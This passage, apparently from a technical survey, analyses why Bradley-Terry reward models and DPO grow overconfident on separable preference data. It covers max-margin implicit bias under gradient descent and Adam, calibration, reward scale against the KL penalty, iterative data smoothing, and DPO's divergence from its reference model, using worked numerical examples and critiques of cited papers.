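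In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this phase lasts. It ends when the gradient shrinks to about the size of ε. This happens when the smallest margin is near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 at the default ε of 10^(−8). At that margin, the predicted probability of the recorded choice differs from 1 by one part in 100 million. The phase may end sooner in a very large model, because the gradient is spread over more parameters. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over a billion parameters, each entry is about 3 × 10^(−5), and it falls to 10^(−8) at a margin of about 8. Either way, logarithmic growth describes Adam poorly at the margins where predictions first become extreme.

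Adam also converges to a different direction from gradient descent. On a single pair with feature difference (3, 1), gradient descent increases the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, whereas Adam increases both equally because it discards most of the information about the size of each gradient entry. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, without ε, Adam converges to the direction with the largest max-norm margin, which maximizes the smallest margin when the limit is on the size of the largest weight rather than the overall length of the weight vector. For suitable learning-rate schedules, Adam converges in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent converges to its own limit.

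With a positive ε, Adam's updates eventually become proportional to the gradient, and earlier work had shown that the weights then turn towards the same max-margin direction as under gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári proved that this turn can be extremely slow. If the learning rate decays as 1/√t, the updates become nearly proportional to the gradient after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps, but closing a fixed fraction of the gap between the two directions takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate decays as 1/t, closing that fraction takes a number of steps exponential in a power of 1/ε. They tested the theory on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. At the smallest ε they tried, 10^(−11), more than 83% of the gap in margin remained when the updates were already close to proportional to the gradient.

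These results assume that every step uses the whole dataset, which language model training never does. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam instead processes one example at a time, its limiting direction depends on the data, and on some datasets it is the gradient descent direction even without ε. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) studies a simplified Adam without running averages, in which ε shrinks during training, and finds that how fast ε shrinks determines the limiting direction. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that the learning-rate schedule also affects the direction. It is therefore hard to predict which separating direction a real reward model will approach, although all these methods keep enlarging the margins.

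AdamW keeps the weights finite even on separable data, because at every step it also shrinks each parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. If the rest of the update moves a parameter by at most the learning rate, the two effects balance when the parameter's size is 1/λ. According to *Watch Your Step*, Xie and Li proved in 2024 that any point where AdamW settles satisfies the conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest parameter. The limit can be loose, since λ = 0.01 allows every parameter to reach a size of 100.

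### Neural networks and short runs

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires fixed features. It applies directly to a reward model when only the final linear layer is trained and the data are separable in that layer's input features. Most preference training also updates the layers below, so the features change.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number k multiplies the output by k^D, for some fixed D. Networks of linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms, with D equal to the number of layers. Once the total loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side, the loss goes to zero and the parameters grow without limit. The smallest margin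 divided by the D-th power of the length of the parameter vector tends to rise, and a smoothed version of this ratio never falls.

The length of the parameter vector grows like (log t)^(1/D), more slowly than in a linear model. The output scales with the D-th power of that length, so the margins still grow like log t at any depth. The conclusion about direction is weaker. Any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but a direction far from the best one can also satisfy them.

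Transformers do not fit this definition exactly, because they contain normalization layers and often bias terms. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) relaxes the requirement, but its results apply only once the training loss is small enough.

Experiments on image classifiers agree with the theory. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photo dataset without regularization. The length of the last layer's weights was 13.6 after 50 passes over the data, 20.3 after 400 and 27.5 after 4,000, or about 7 more for every tenfold increase in training. Over the same period, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. In theory, the validation loss rises because the loss on any validation example that the max-margin direction misclassifies grows like log t.

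Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits, raising the learning rate as the loss fell, and brought the training loss below 10^(−800) within 9,000 passes. A loss that small requires every margin to exceed 1,800.

Preference training is far shorter, often a single pass. The linear approximation of a large model also holds only near the starting parameters, while the theorem describes weights that go to infinity. For one pair, the parameters must move a distance m/√c to reach a margin m. If the features are large, the approximation may hold up to a moderate margin, but we can't expect it to hold in the limit.

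Support pairs also dominate the gradient much less in a short run. If the pairs (1, 0) and (3, 1) have margins of 1 and 3, the first has only 5.7 times the gradient weight of the second. At margins of 10 and 30, the factor is about 485 million. A reward model whose margins are mostly between 1 and 3 has therefore learned from most of its data, and its weights may point far from the max-margin direction.

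## Why reward models become overconfident

Short preference runs stop well before the limit that the theorems describe. But a reward model becomes overconfident once its margins exceed what people's actual agreement justifies, which can happen long before the margins become enormous. The model can then rank responses as well as before while its predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

### Accuracy and calibration

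Developers judge reward models mainly by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, as the definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows. Calibration also depends on the size of the difference. When a calibrated model gives the higher-scoring response a 90% chance of being preferred in some group of pairs, people prefer that response in about 90% of them.

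Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every margin by that number without changing its sign, so accuracy stays the same. A margin of log 3 means a predicted probability of 75%. Doubling it gives log 9, or 90%, and multiplying it by five gives 99.6%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier labelers by halving every reward difference, which turns a labeler who is right 90% of the time into one who is right 75% of the time.

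Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and all its margins have the same size, +m for the correct pairs and −m for the others. Its average loss on those pairs is

0.75 log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.25 log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + m/4

The slope of this expression is 1/4 − σ(−m), which is zero at m = log 3. The predicted probability there is 75%, the same as the accuracy.

| Margin m | Predicted probability of the higher-scoring response | Accuracy | Held-out loss |
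|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (log 3) | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 75% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 75% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 75% | 2.50 |

A model that gave every pair 50% would have a loss of 0.693. Once the margin m passes about 2.4, the reward model's loss is higher than that, although it still ranks three out of four pairs correctly. At large margins, the correctly ranked pairs contribute almost nothing to the loss, while the incorrectly ranked pairs add 0.25 for each further unit of margin. The loss keeps falling on training pairs that the model ranks correctly, so the training loss alone cannot show when the margins have become too large.

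*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives another reason why reward scores are not calibrated probabilities: a single score has no meaning as a probability on its own. This is true, but it is a separate problem from overconfidence. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability, which can be right or wrong.

"Calibration" also has a second meaning in work on language models. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that much of the literature studies whether a chatbot expresses the right amount of confidence in its own answers. A reward model's probabilities are instead about which response people will prefer. If people like confident answers, even a perfectly calibrated reward model could train a chatbot to sound too sure of itself.

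### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so their scale matters there. If every reward is s times larger, the RLHF objective becomes

average of s · r − β · KL = s · (average of r − (β/s) · KL)

The factor s outside the parentheses does not affect which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by s therefore has the same effect as dividing β by s, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The same result follows from the formula for the best policy, π_ref · exp(r/β), which depends on r and β only through their ratio.

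The effect can be large for rare responses. Suppose the reference model produces a certain flawed response once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 unit above every other response. With β = 0.5, the best policy produces the flawed response 0.7% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by five raises this to 96% without changing the ranking.

Raising β from 0.5 to 2.5 would undo this exactly. Developers can therefore compensate for a uniform change of scale by retuning β for each reward model, for example by checking how far the trained policy has moved. If they reuse the β from an earlier project, or train the reward model for longer without adjusting β, the penalty will be weaker than they intended.

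Best-of-n selection is unaffected by the problem because it draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. It also limits the harm from one mistake. With n = 16, the flawed response appears among the samples only 1.6% of the time, so best-of-n cannot choose it more often than that, however high its score.

Best-of-n can still suffer from ranking errors. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) used reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to each question in MT-bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades. With standard reward models, the grades peaked at n = 64, and with the smaller of the two models they fell slightly at n = 256. The reward models must have ranked some worse answers above better ones, because inflated rewards cannot explain this decline. A larger n created more opportunities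 for such errors. With reward models trained on targets that reflected how much better GPT-4 had rated the winner, the grades kept improving, so the softer targets seem to have improved the ranking as well as the probabilities.

### What reward normalization repairs

Normalization usually means subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over a large sample of responses. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant, and dividing by the standard deviation puts different reward models on a common scale, so the same β has a similar effect with each.

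Setting the spread to 1 does not make the probabilities correct, because the right spread depends on how strongly people agree. Developers need held-out labels to correct the probabilities. Platt scaling, a standard method, multiplies each margin by a number a and adds a number b, both fitted to those labels, before applying the sigmoid. In the example with 75% accuracy and margins of 5, a = 0.22 and b = 0 reduce the held-out loss from 1.26 to 0.56. For preferences, b should be zero, since otherwise the probabilities of "A beats B" and "B beats A" don't add up to 1.

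Normalization and Platt scaling with b = 0 both keep the order of the responses, so neither can correct a ranking error. They also keep the ratios between margins. In the earlier example with feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1), training gave the second pair three times the margin of the first, regardless of people's true preferences. Dividing both margins by the same number doesn't change that ratio.

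The necessary correction can also differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses from the reference model to each of 10 prompts and compared the scores with their ranks within each prompt. The relation between score and rank varied across prompts, so no single rescaling would have aligned them all. Normalizing within each prompt puts the prompts on the same scale, but it can exaggerate trivial differences. With only two responses, it always turns the scores into +1 and −1, even if they were only 0.01 apart.

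### Rarely compared responses and iterative data smoothing

In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that a reward model's held-out loss can start rising after a single pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to responses that appear in very few comparisons. Their theorem generalizes the example with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and a single comparison of another. It shows that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which the fully optimized fit has an arbitrarily large expected loss with probability at least 0.09. This bound comes from multiplying the probability that the rare response appears in exactly one comparison (at least 0.36) by the probability that it wins that comparison (about 0.27).

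They also show why very short training avoids such errors. If all the rewards start equal, one gradient step gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses 269, for a net score of about +462. The third response is compared only once, so it can score at most +1 and stays below the first. However, the scores now depend partly on how often a response was compared. The second response scores about −462, far below the third, although their true rewards are equal.

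Iterative data smoothing addresses this overconfidence by changing the labels during training. Every label starts at 1 for the recorded winner. After each pass, the algorithm replaces the label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction. If the weight on the prediction is 0.7 and the model gives the winner a 60% chance, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The margin that minimizes the loss for that label is log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, rather than infinity.

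The idea is that the rewards of frequently compared responses change quickly, before their labels have moved much, and so come to match the observed preferences. Rarely compared responses learn slowly, and their labels soften before their rewards have moved far. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a single pair. If the labels barely change during the run and the rewards have time to settle, the predicted probability ends up close to μ, the fraction of comparisons that the response won. Their bound on the remaining error includes the term

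e^(−μ(1−μ)αnT)

where α is the learning rate, n the number of comparisons and T the training time. When all the labels for a pair agree, μ is 1, this term equals 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Unfortunately, this is the usual case in preference data, where most pairs have one label.

We can solve their equations directly for this case. The predicted probability rises from 0.5, the label falls from 1, and they meet at a finite margin m that satisfies

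m(1 + e^m) = αn / (label update rate)

If the right-hand side is 1, the margin stops at 0.40, a probability of 60%. If it is 100, the margin stops at 3.36, or 97%. Many unanimous comparisons sensibly produce more confidence than a single label, but how much more depends on two step sizes that the developer picks.

When labels conflict, running iterative data smoothing forever erases what the reward model has learned, because the only fixed point is a label of one half and a reward difference of zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and tried a variant for which the true rewards are a fixed point, but it performed worse and overfitted. The method therefore still depends on stopping at a suitable time.

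In their main experiments, they trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a larger reward model, so they knew the "true" reward of every response. With standard training, the held-out loss began rising after one or two passes. With iterative data smoothing, it fell and then leveled off. They then picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and trained a policy against it. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps with the standard reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one.

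These results are encouraging, but two details make them harder to interpret. The researchers found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint after every pass, which is a form of early stopping and must account for some of the smooth decline in loss. They also used the same KL coefficient, 0.001, for both policies. If smoothing made the reward differences smaller, the KL penalty was relatively stronger for the smoothed policy, so the difference in reward scale may explain part of the gap.

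When the experiment was repeated on a dataset of summaries, standard training hardly reduced held-out accuracy, whereas accuracy dropped noticeably on the Helpful and Harmless data. The policies trained on the two kinds of reward model still differed considerably in true reward, a difference that developers could miss if they check only accuracy.

### Measurements of calibration

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, such as 80% to 90%, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. In preference data, the recorded winner always comes first, so *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair in both orders.

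Calibration error is less sensitive to extreme margins than the loss. In the 75% example, raising the margin from 5 to 10 doubles the loss but increases the calibration error only from 0.243 to 0.250. Once nearly all predictions are close to 0 or 1, the calibration error roughly equals the error rate.

*RewardUQ* trained reward models based on Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for one pass over the data. It tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is clearly better, and the calibration error was mostly below 0.10. This is good evidence that reward models can be reasonably calibrated after one pass, but not that they usually are, because the researchers had discarded settings with an error above 0.05 on their validation data. Most of their models also averaged the rewards of several networks, which tends to make scores less extreme. The effect of size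 is unclear. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50% and were slightly overconfident elsewhere, yet the researchers suspect that overconfidence is worse in larger models.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Part of this correlation may be automatic, because a model with extreme scores has a calibration error proportional to its error rate. The formula in their appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four rewards, but a Bradley-Terry reward model requires exponentials of the rewards. If the computation followed the printed formula, the results depend on the arbitrary additive constant in each model's scores.

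The clearest improvement in calibration comes from models that do not use Bradley-Terry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to predict the probabilities of different quality ratings. On RewardBench, the calibration error was 26.7% for the Qwen 2.5 baseline, 10.6% for the first version of the new model and 5.2% for the second. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 81% and 91%, which left fewer errors on which the models could be overconfident. *WildReward* (2026), which also trains on ratings, fitted Platt scaling on half of its test data and measured calibration on the other half. This tests whether larger margins go with higher accuracy, but the scaling removes any overall inflation in confidence before calibration is measured.

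Benchmarks with a clear right answer also cannot test whether a reward model predicts disagreement among people. If 60% of people prefer one of two reasonable answers, the model should give that answer a probability of 60%, but these benchmarks rarely include such pairs. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this by using the part of RewardBench that draws on human preference datasets. They found that the implicit reward of a 7-billion-parameter DPO model was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. No single rescaling could correct both, since it moves every probability towards 50% or every probability away from it.

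### Are reward models underfitted in practice?

Azar and colleagues argued that overconfidence should be a smaller problem for RLHF than for DPO. Fitting a unanimous preference exactly requires an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β. They observed that real reward models do not reach infinite differences because developers regularize them. In their view, this "underfitting" is crucial to keeping the policy near the reference model, and DPO loses it by skipping the reward model.

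The claim that reward models are underfitted is true but uninformative when the optimum is infinite, because every reward model falls short of it. The reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence for a stronger version of the claim, since they were far from fitting every training label.

Reward models overfit quickly when their margins are compared with those that would best predict new preferences. Held-out loss rose after one or two passes through the data in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. *Command A* describes a collapse on the second pass. To avoid it, Cohere's researchers trained on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on 350,000 better ones, instead of repeating the same data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues have proved that gradient descent is miscalibrated at convergence for linear models with more features than pairs.

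Loss can rise without the ranking getting worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes an ordinary language model with a billion parameters, trained 64 times on the same text. Its validation loss rose, but the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions kept widening. In reward models, the ranking does seem to get worse. Those trained by Verhoeven and colleagues performed best on unseen pairs after the first pass, and Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy fall on one of their two datasets.

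Verhoeven and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism that the theory predicts. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. The models gave the winner a higher probability when users had expressed a strong preference, but mostly on pairs in their training data. Training seems to have enlarged margins on easy pairs that the models already ranked correctly, without making similar held-out pairs easier to recognize. The training loss for PRISM used preference strength, which could explain the pattern there, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use it.

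The habit of stopping after one pass is therefore mostly what protects RLHF, and DPO can use the same protection, as Azar and colleagues mention. It is not always enough, because in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, policies eventually got worse even when they trained against the standard reward model with the lowest validation loss. RLHF does have the practical advantage that developers can measure a finished reward model, rescale it and choose β before they change the policy, whereas in DPO every increase in the margin already changes the policy.

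## How DPO moves away from its reference model in theory

In DPO, the margin of a pair is β times its log-ratio gap h. If margins grow without limit, so does h, and the policy's odds between the two responses move ever further from the reference model's. This can happen even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

### Why β cannot contain a unanimous preference

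Azar and colleagues explain the failure with just two responses. Suppose that people prefer the first to the second with probability p. The Bradley-Terry model then requires a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). Since the best policy reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), its log-ratio gap is

h = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

| Preference probability p | Reward difference | Gap h at β = 0.1 | Gap h at β = 1 |
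|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 nats | 4.60 nats |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 92.1 nats | 9.21 nats |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

As long as p is below 1, making β ten times larger makes the gap ten times smaller, as intended. At p = 1 the reward difference is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β, so the best policy never produces the loser, however strong the penalty. The problem builds up gradually as p approaches 1, because the log-odds become steeper. Raising p from 99% to 99.3% widens the gap about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

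DPO is trained on recorded choices, which can be unanimous even if the true preferences never are. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that a true probability of 1 would require an unbounded reward, and they assume that real rewards are bounded. But Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that shows up as 100% in a small sample. With β = 0.1, the policy should have a gap of 13.9 nats, but the best fit to the sample has an infinite gap.

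### Where the probability can go

This argument determines the odds between the winner and the loser, but not which responses gain the probability taken from the loser. Fisch and colleagues answer that question under three simplifying assumptions: there are no prompts, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that every global minimizer of the DPO loss then has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair, for any positive β. No finite parameters achieve this, so training can only approach these minimizers as limits.

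By their Corollary 1, a policy minimizes the loss if and only if it gives every loser zero probability and every winner positive probability, provided the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The winner's probability can be tiny because the loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.3, the loser 0.3 and a third response, which is not in the data, 0.4. A policy with probabilities of 0.999, 0 and 0.001 has zero loss. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.001, 0 and 0.999, although it produces the winner 300 times less often than the reference model. The minimizers therefore include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses that are not in the preference data.

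The corollary shows that the loss permits bad minimizers, but gradient descent avoids them under the same assumptions. If each response has its own parameter θ and a probability proportional to exp(θ), the log-odds of the winner against the loser are the difference between their parameters. Gradient descent raises the winner's parameter, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the parameters of unseen responses unchanged. When the difference between the two reaches 20 nats, the winner's odds against any unseen response have risen by a factor of e^10. The winners eventually have almost all the probability.

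Language models share parameters across responses, which changes the outcome. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words policy, which picks each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C, that start out equally likely, and the winner is "A A B" and the loser is "B C C". The winner has two more A's and two fewer C's than the loser, so gradient descent raises A's parameter, lowers C's and leaves B's unchanged.

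| Gap h | Probability of "A A B" (winner) | Probability of "B C C" (loser) | Probability of "A A A" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 nats | 10.8% | 0.2% | 29.4% |
| 20 nats | 0.7% | about 10^(−11) | 98.0% |

The winner's probability rises at first and then falls below its starting value, because B becomes rare compared with A. At β = 0.1, the last row corresponds to a margin of only 2. Fisch and colleagues prove that when the winner and loser have equal length and their counts differ for more than one word, gradient descent steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability. The probability moves to text that repeats the word whose count in the winner most exceeds its count in the loser. Real language models take word order into account, but researchers have seen winners' probabilities fall in real DPO runs too.

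Moving probability to unseen responses can help. Song and colleagues consider three responses with features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features, up to a constant. Suppose the only comparison in the data is one in which the second response beats the third. Training then increases the weight on the first feature and decreases the weight on the second, so the first response gains the most. If the first response is the best of the three, DPO has correctly extrapolated beyond its data, even though the probability of the second response has fallen. The mathematics is the same as in the bag-of-words example, and whether the result is an improvement or gibberish depends on whether the shared features predict quality outside the data.

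### What β changes during training

For a single pair, we can calculate the effect of β exactly if we treat h as a linear function of the parameters. Let c be the squared length of the gradient of h. Under gradient flow, the gap grows at the rate

dh/dt = β c σ(−βh)

With m = βh, the earlier solution for a single pair becomes

m + e^m = 1 + β²ct, with h = m/β

| Training time t (with c = 1) | Gap h at β = 0.1 | Gap h at β = 0.5 |
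|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 nats | 1.9 nats |
| 100 | 4.4 nats | 6.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 21.8 nats | 11.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 45.7 nats | 15.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 nats | 24.9 nats |

The policy moves faster at first with β = 0.5 than with β = 0.1, because the initial rate is βc/2. The larger β also makes the gradient weight shrink sooner, because a given margin corresponds to a smaller gap. The gap at β = 0.1 overtakes the gap at β = 0.5 at a training time of about 190. Late in training, each tenfold increase in time adds about 2.3/β to the gap, which is 23 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at β = 0.5. Neither value stops the growth. As Fisch and colleagues write, β can limit how fast the optimizer approaches the degenerate solution, but it does not change that solution.

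For a run of fixed length, some intermediate β produces the largest gap. Setting the derivative of h with respect to β to zero gives m = 2, whatever the values of c and t. The policy therefore moves furthest when β is set so that the margin reaches 2 just as training ends. With c = 1 and t = 10,000, this is β = 0.029, and the gap is 69 nats. With a smaller β, the policy learns too slowly to get that far, and with a larger β, the gradient shrinks too early.

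*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports this pattern in a language model with 4 billion parameters. The experiment covered 14 values of β, using stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate throughout.

| β | Average gap h on held-out pairs | KL(π, π_ref) per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 0.0025 | 152 nats | 1.00 nats |
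| 0.01 | 75 nats | 0.54 nats |
| 0.075 | 22 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 0.3 | 12 nats | 0.01 nats |

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops when βσ(−βh) falls to a threshold τ. The model predicts no movement when β is below 2τ and the largest gap when β is about 4.6τ. Its curve has roughly the right shape but is about three times as high as the measured averages. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs and acknowledges that the agreement is therefore not an independent test.

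Most developers are unlikely to notice the peak, since they use larger values of β and optimizers like Adam. Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient, including the factor β. From the gradients in two training runs, Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation would be half gone at a β of about 10^(−5) in one and 7 × 10^(−7) in the other, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. With Adam, then, a larger β speeds up early training little, if at all, but the gradient weight still shrinks at a smaller gap. The common belief that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference model is therefore roughly right for a finite run with Adam.

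The training loss does not measure how far the policy has moved, because it depends on β and h only through their product. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six passes over the data, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences from the reference model were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β, which removes β's direct effect on update size and makes such differences visible. But dividing the loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so on separable data the gap still has no finite limit.

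### Diverging log-ratios and the two KL divergences

The KL divergence can be finite even when the log-ratio gap is infinite. RLHF penalizes KL(π, π_ref), which averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that responses with zero probability under the policy therefore don't affect this divergence.

The opposite divergence, KL(π_ref, π), averages log(π_ref/π) over responses that the reference model generates. The reference model still produces the loser, so this average grows without limit as the policy's probability for it goes to zero. The contrast is easy to see with only two responses, each of which has a probability of one half under the reference model:

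| Gap h | KL(π, π_ref) | KL(π_ref, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.65 nats | 1.8 nats |
| 46 nats | 0.69 nats | 22.3 nats |
| 92 nats | 0.69 nats | 45.3 nats |

On a finite set of responses, KL(π, π_ref) is bounded if the reference model gives every response a positive probability. The policy's probability for a response is at most 1, so log(π/π_ref) is at most log(1/π_ref). The divergence is therefore at most log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability the reference model gives any response.

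This bound applies to language models if their responses have a maximum length, but it is far too loose to be useful. Suppose the least likely token at every position has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. The bound is then 732 nats for 53 tokens and 3,454 nats for 250 tokens. A policy could reach it by answering every prompt with the string of tokens least likely under the reference model. Song and colleagues trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens and measured a KL(π, π_ref) after DPO of 45 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 nats for one with 2.8 billion. A divergence of 45 nats means that the policy's summaries are typically around 10^19 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

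KL(π, π_ref) can be small even when the probabilities of some responses have changed greatly. For example, if the policy produces a response 1% of the time, and that is e^100 times its probability under the reference model, the response adds only 1 nat to the divergence.

Song and colleagues also show that DPO can fail badly even if its implicit reward is accurate on average. In a numerical version of their construction, all responses are equally good, β is 0.1, and the reference model produces a certain response once in 10,000 samples. The implicit reward is 10 units too high for this response and exact for all others, so its mean squared error over the reference model's responses is 0.01. But the error multiplies the odds of the rare response by e^100, so the policy produces almost nothing else. KL(π_ref, π) is then about 91 nats, while KL(π, π_ref) is only 9.2.

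If the reference model gives some responses zero probability, even KL(π, π_ref) can be infinite, because the data don't include these responses and the policy may still produce them. Language models normally give every response a positive probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large rather than infinite.

If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best RLHF policy is guaranteed to satisfy KL(π, π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. DPO has no such guarantee. The best RLHF policy does at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, so its penalty, β · KL, cannot exceed its gain in reward over the reference model, which is at most 2R. Song and colleagues justify the limit on scores by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. The guarantee depends on that practice, because Bradley-Terry training on separable data doesn't limit scores. The bound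 can also be weak. When R = 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 100 nats.

### Does DPO reach the max-margin direction?

The results so far say how large the gaps become, but not in which direction the parameters move. Sasaki and Sato address this by applying the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues to DPO. In their linear approximation, the margin of pair i is

m_i ≈ Φ_i · Δθ

where Φ_i is the pair's feature vector, computed from gradients at the starting parameters, and Δθ is the change in the parameters since then. Under gradient flow, the change after training time T is a weighted sum of these vectors:

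Δθ = Σ A_i Φ_i, where A_i is the integral of σ(−m_i) from 0 to T

A_i is the total gradient weight that pair i has received since training began. If some change in the parameters gives every pair a positive margin, the direction of Δθ converges to the max-margin direction (their Lemma 1). Only the support pairs contribute to that limit.

They also argue that there are few support pairs. Let γ be the smallest margin along the max-margin direction, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the feature vectors. Their Lemma 2 states that there are at most λ/γ² support pairs. The proof uses the fact that λ is also the largest sum of squared margins that any unit-length direction can produce. Along the max-margin direction, each support pair has margin γ, so s support pairs contribute sγ² to this sum, and sγ² cannot exceed λ.

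This bound can never show that support pairs are rare. All n pairs in the data have a margin of at least γ along the max-margin direction, so the same argument gives nγ² ≤ λ. The ratio λ/γ² is therefore always at least n, and the lemma never improves on the trivial limit of n support pairs. Sasaki and Sato report ratios of 14.6 for GPT-2 Small and 11.3 for GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs, and conclude that there are at most 14 and 11 support pairs. These figures are impossible under their definitions. They replaced γ with the smallest margin along the direction that training had reached, but the same inequality holds for any direction with positive margins. Perhaps they used the network's real margins instead of the linearized ones.

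Max-margin theory does not imply that support pairs are rare in large models. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) studies linear classification problems with so many features that every training example becomes a support vector. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that with independent features, the number of features this requires grows faster than the number of examples. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 pairs has 8 million parameters per pair. Its gradient features are surely not independent, so these results don't settle whether support pairs are rare, but they make it risky to assume that they are.

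The experiments provide more direct evidence. During training, Sasaki and Sato calculated what share of the total gradient weight of 1,000 pairs belonged to the top 10% of pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, the share would be 10%.

| Model | Passes over the data | Share of the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1, 100, 1,000 | 10.9%, 28.8%, 39.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1, 100, 1,000 | 11.0%, 32.3%, 43.7% |
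| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1, 2, 3 | 11.8%, 41.8%, 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1, 2, 3 | 11.2%, 39.9%, 43.8% |

The weights clearly become more concentrated, and much sooner in the larger models, although the two groups also used different datasets. Sasaki and Sato interpret this as the behaviour Lemma 1 predicts, where in the limit the weights of support pairs keep growing while those of other pairs level off. In their plots for 100 pairs, a small group does keep gaining weight after the rest have stopped.

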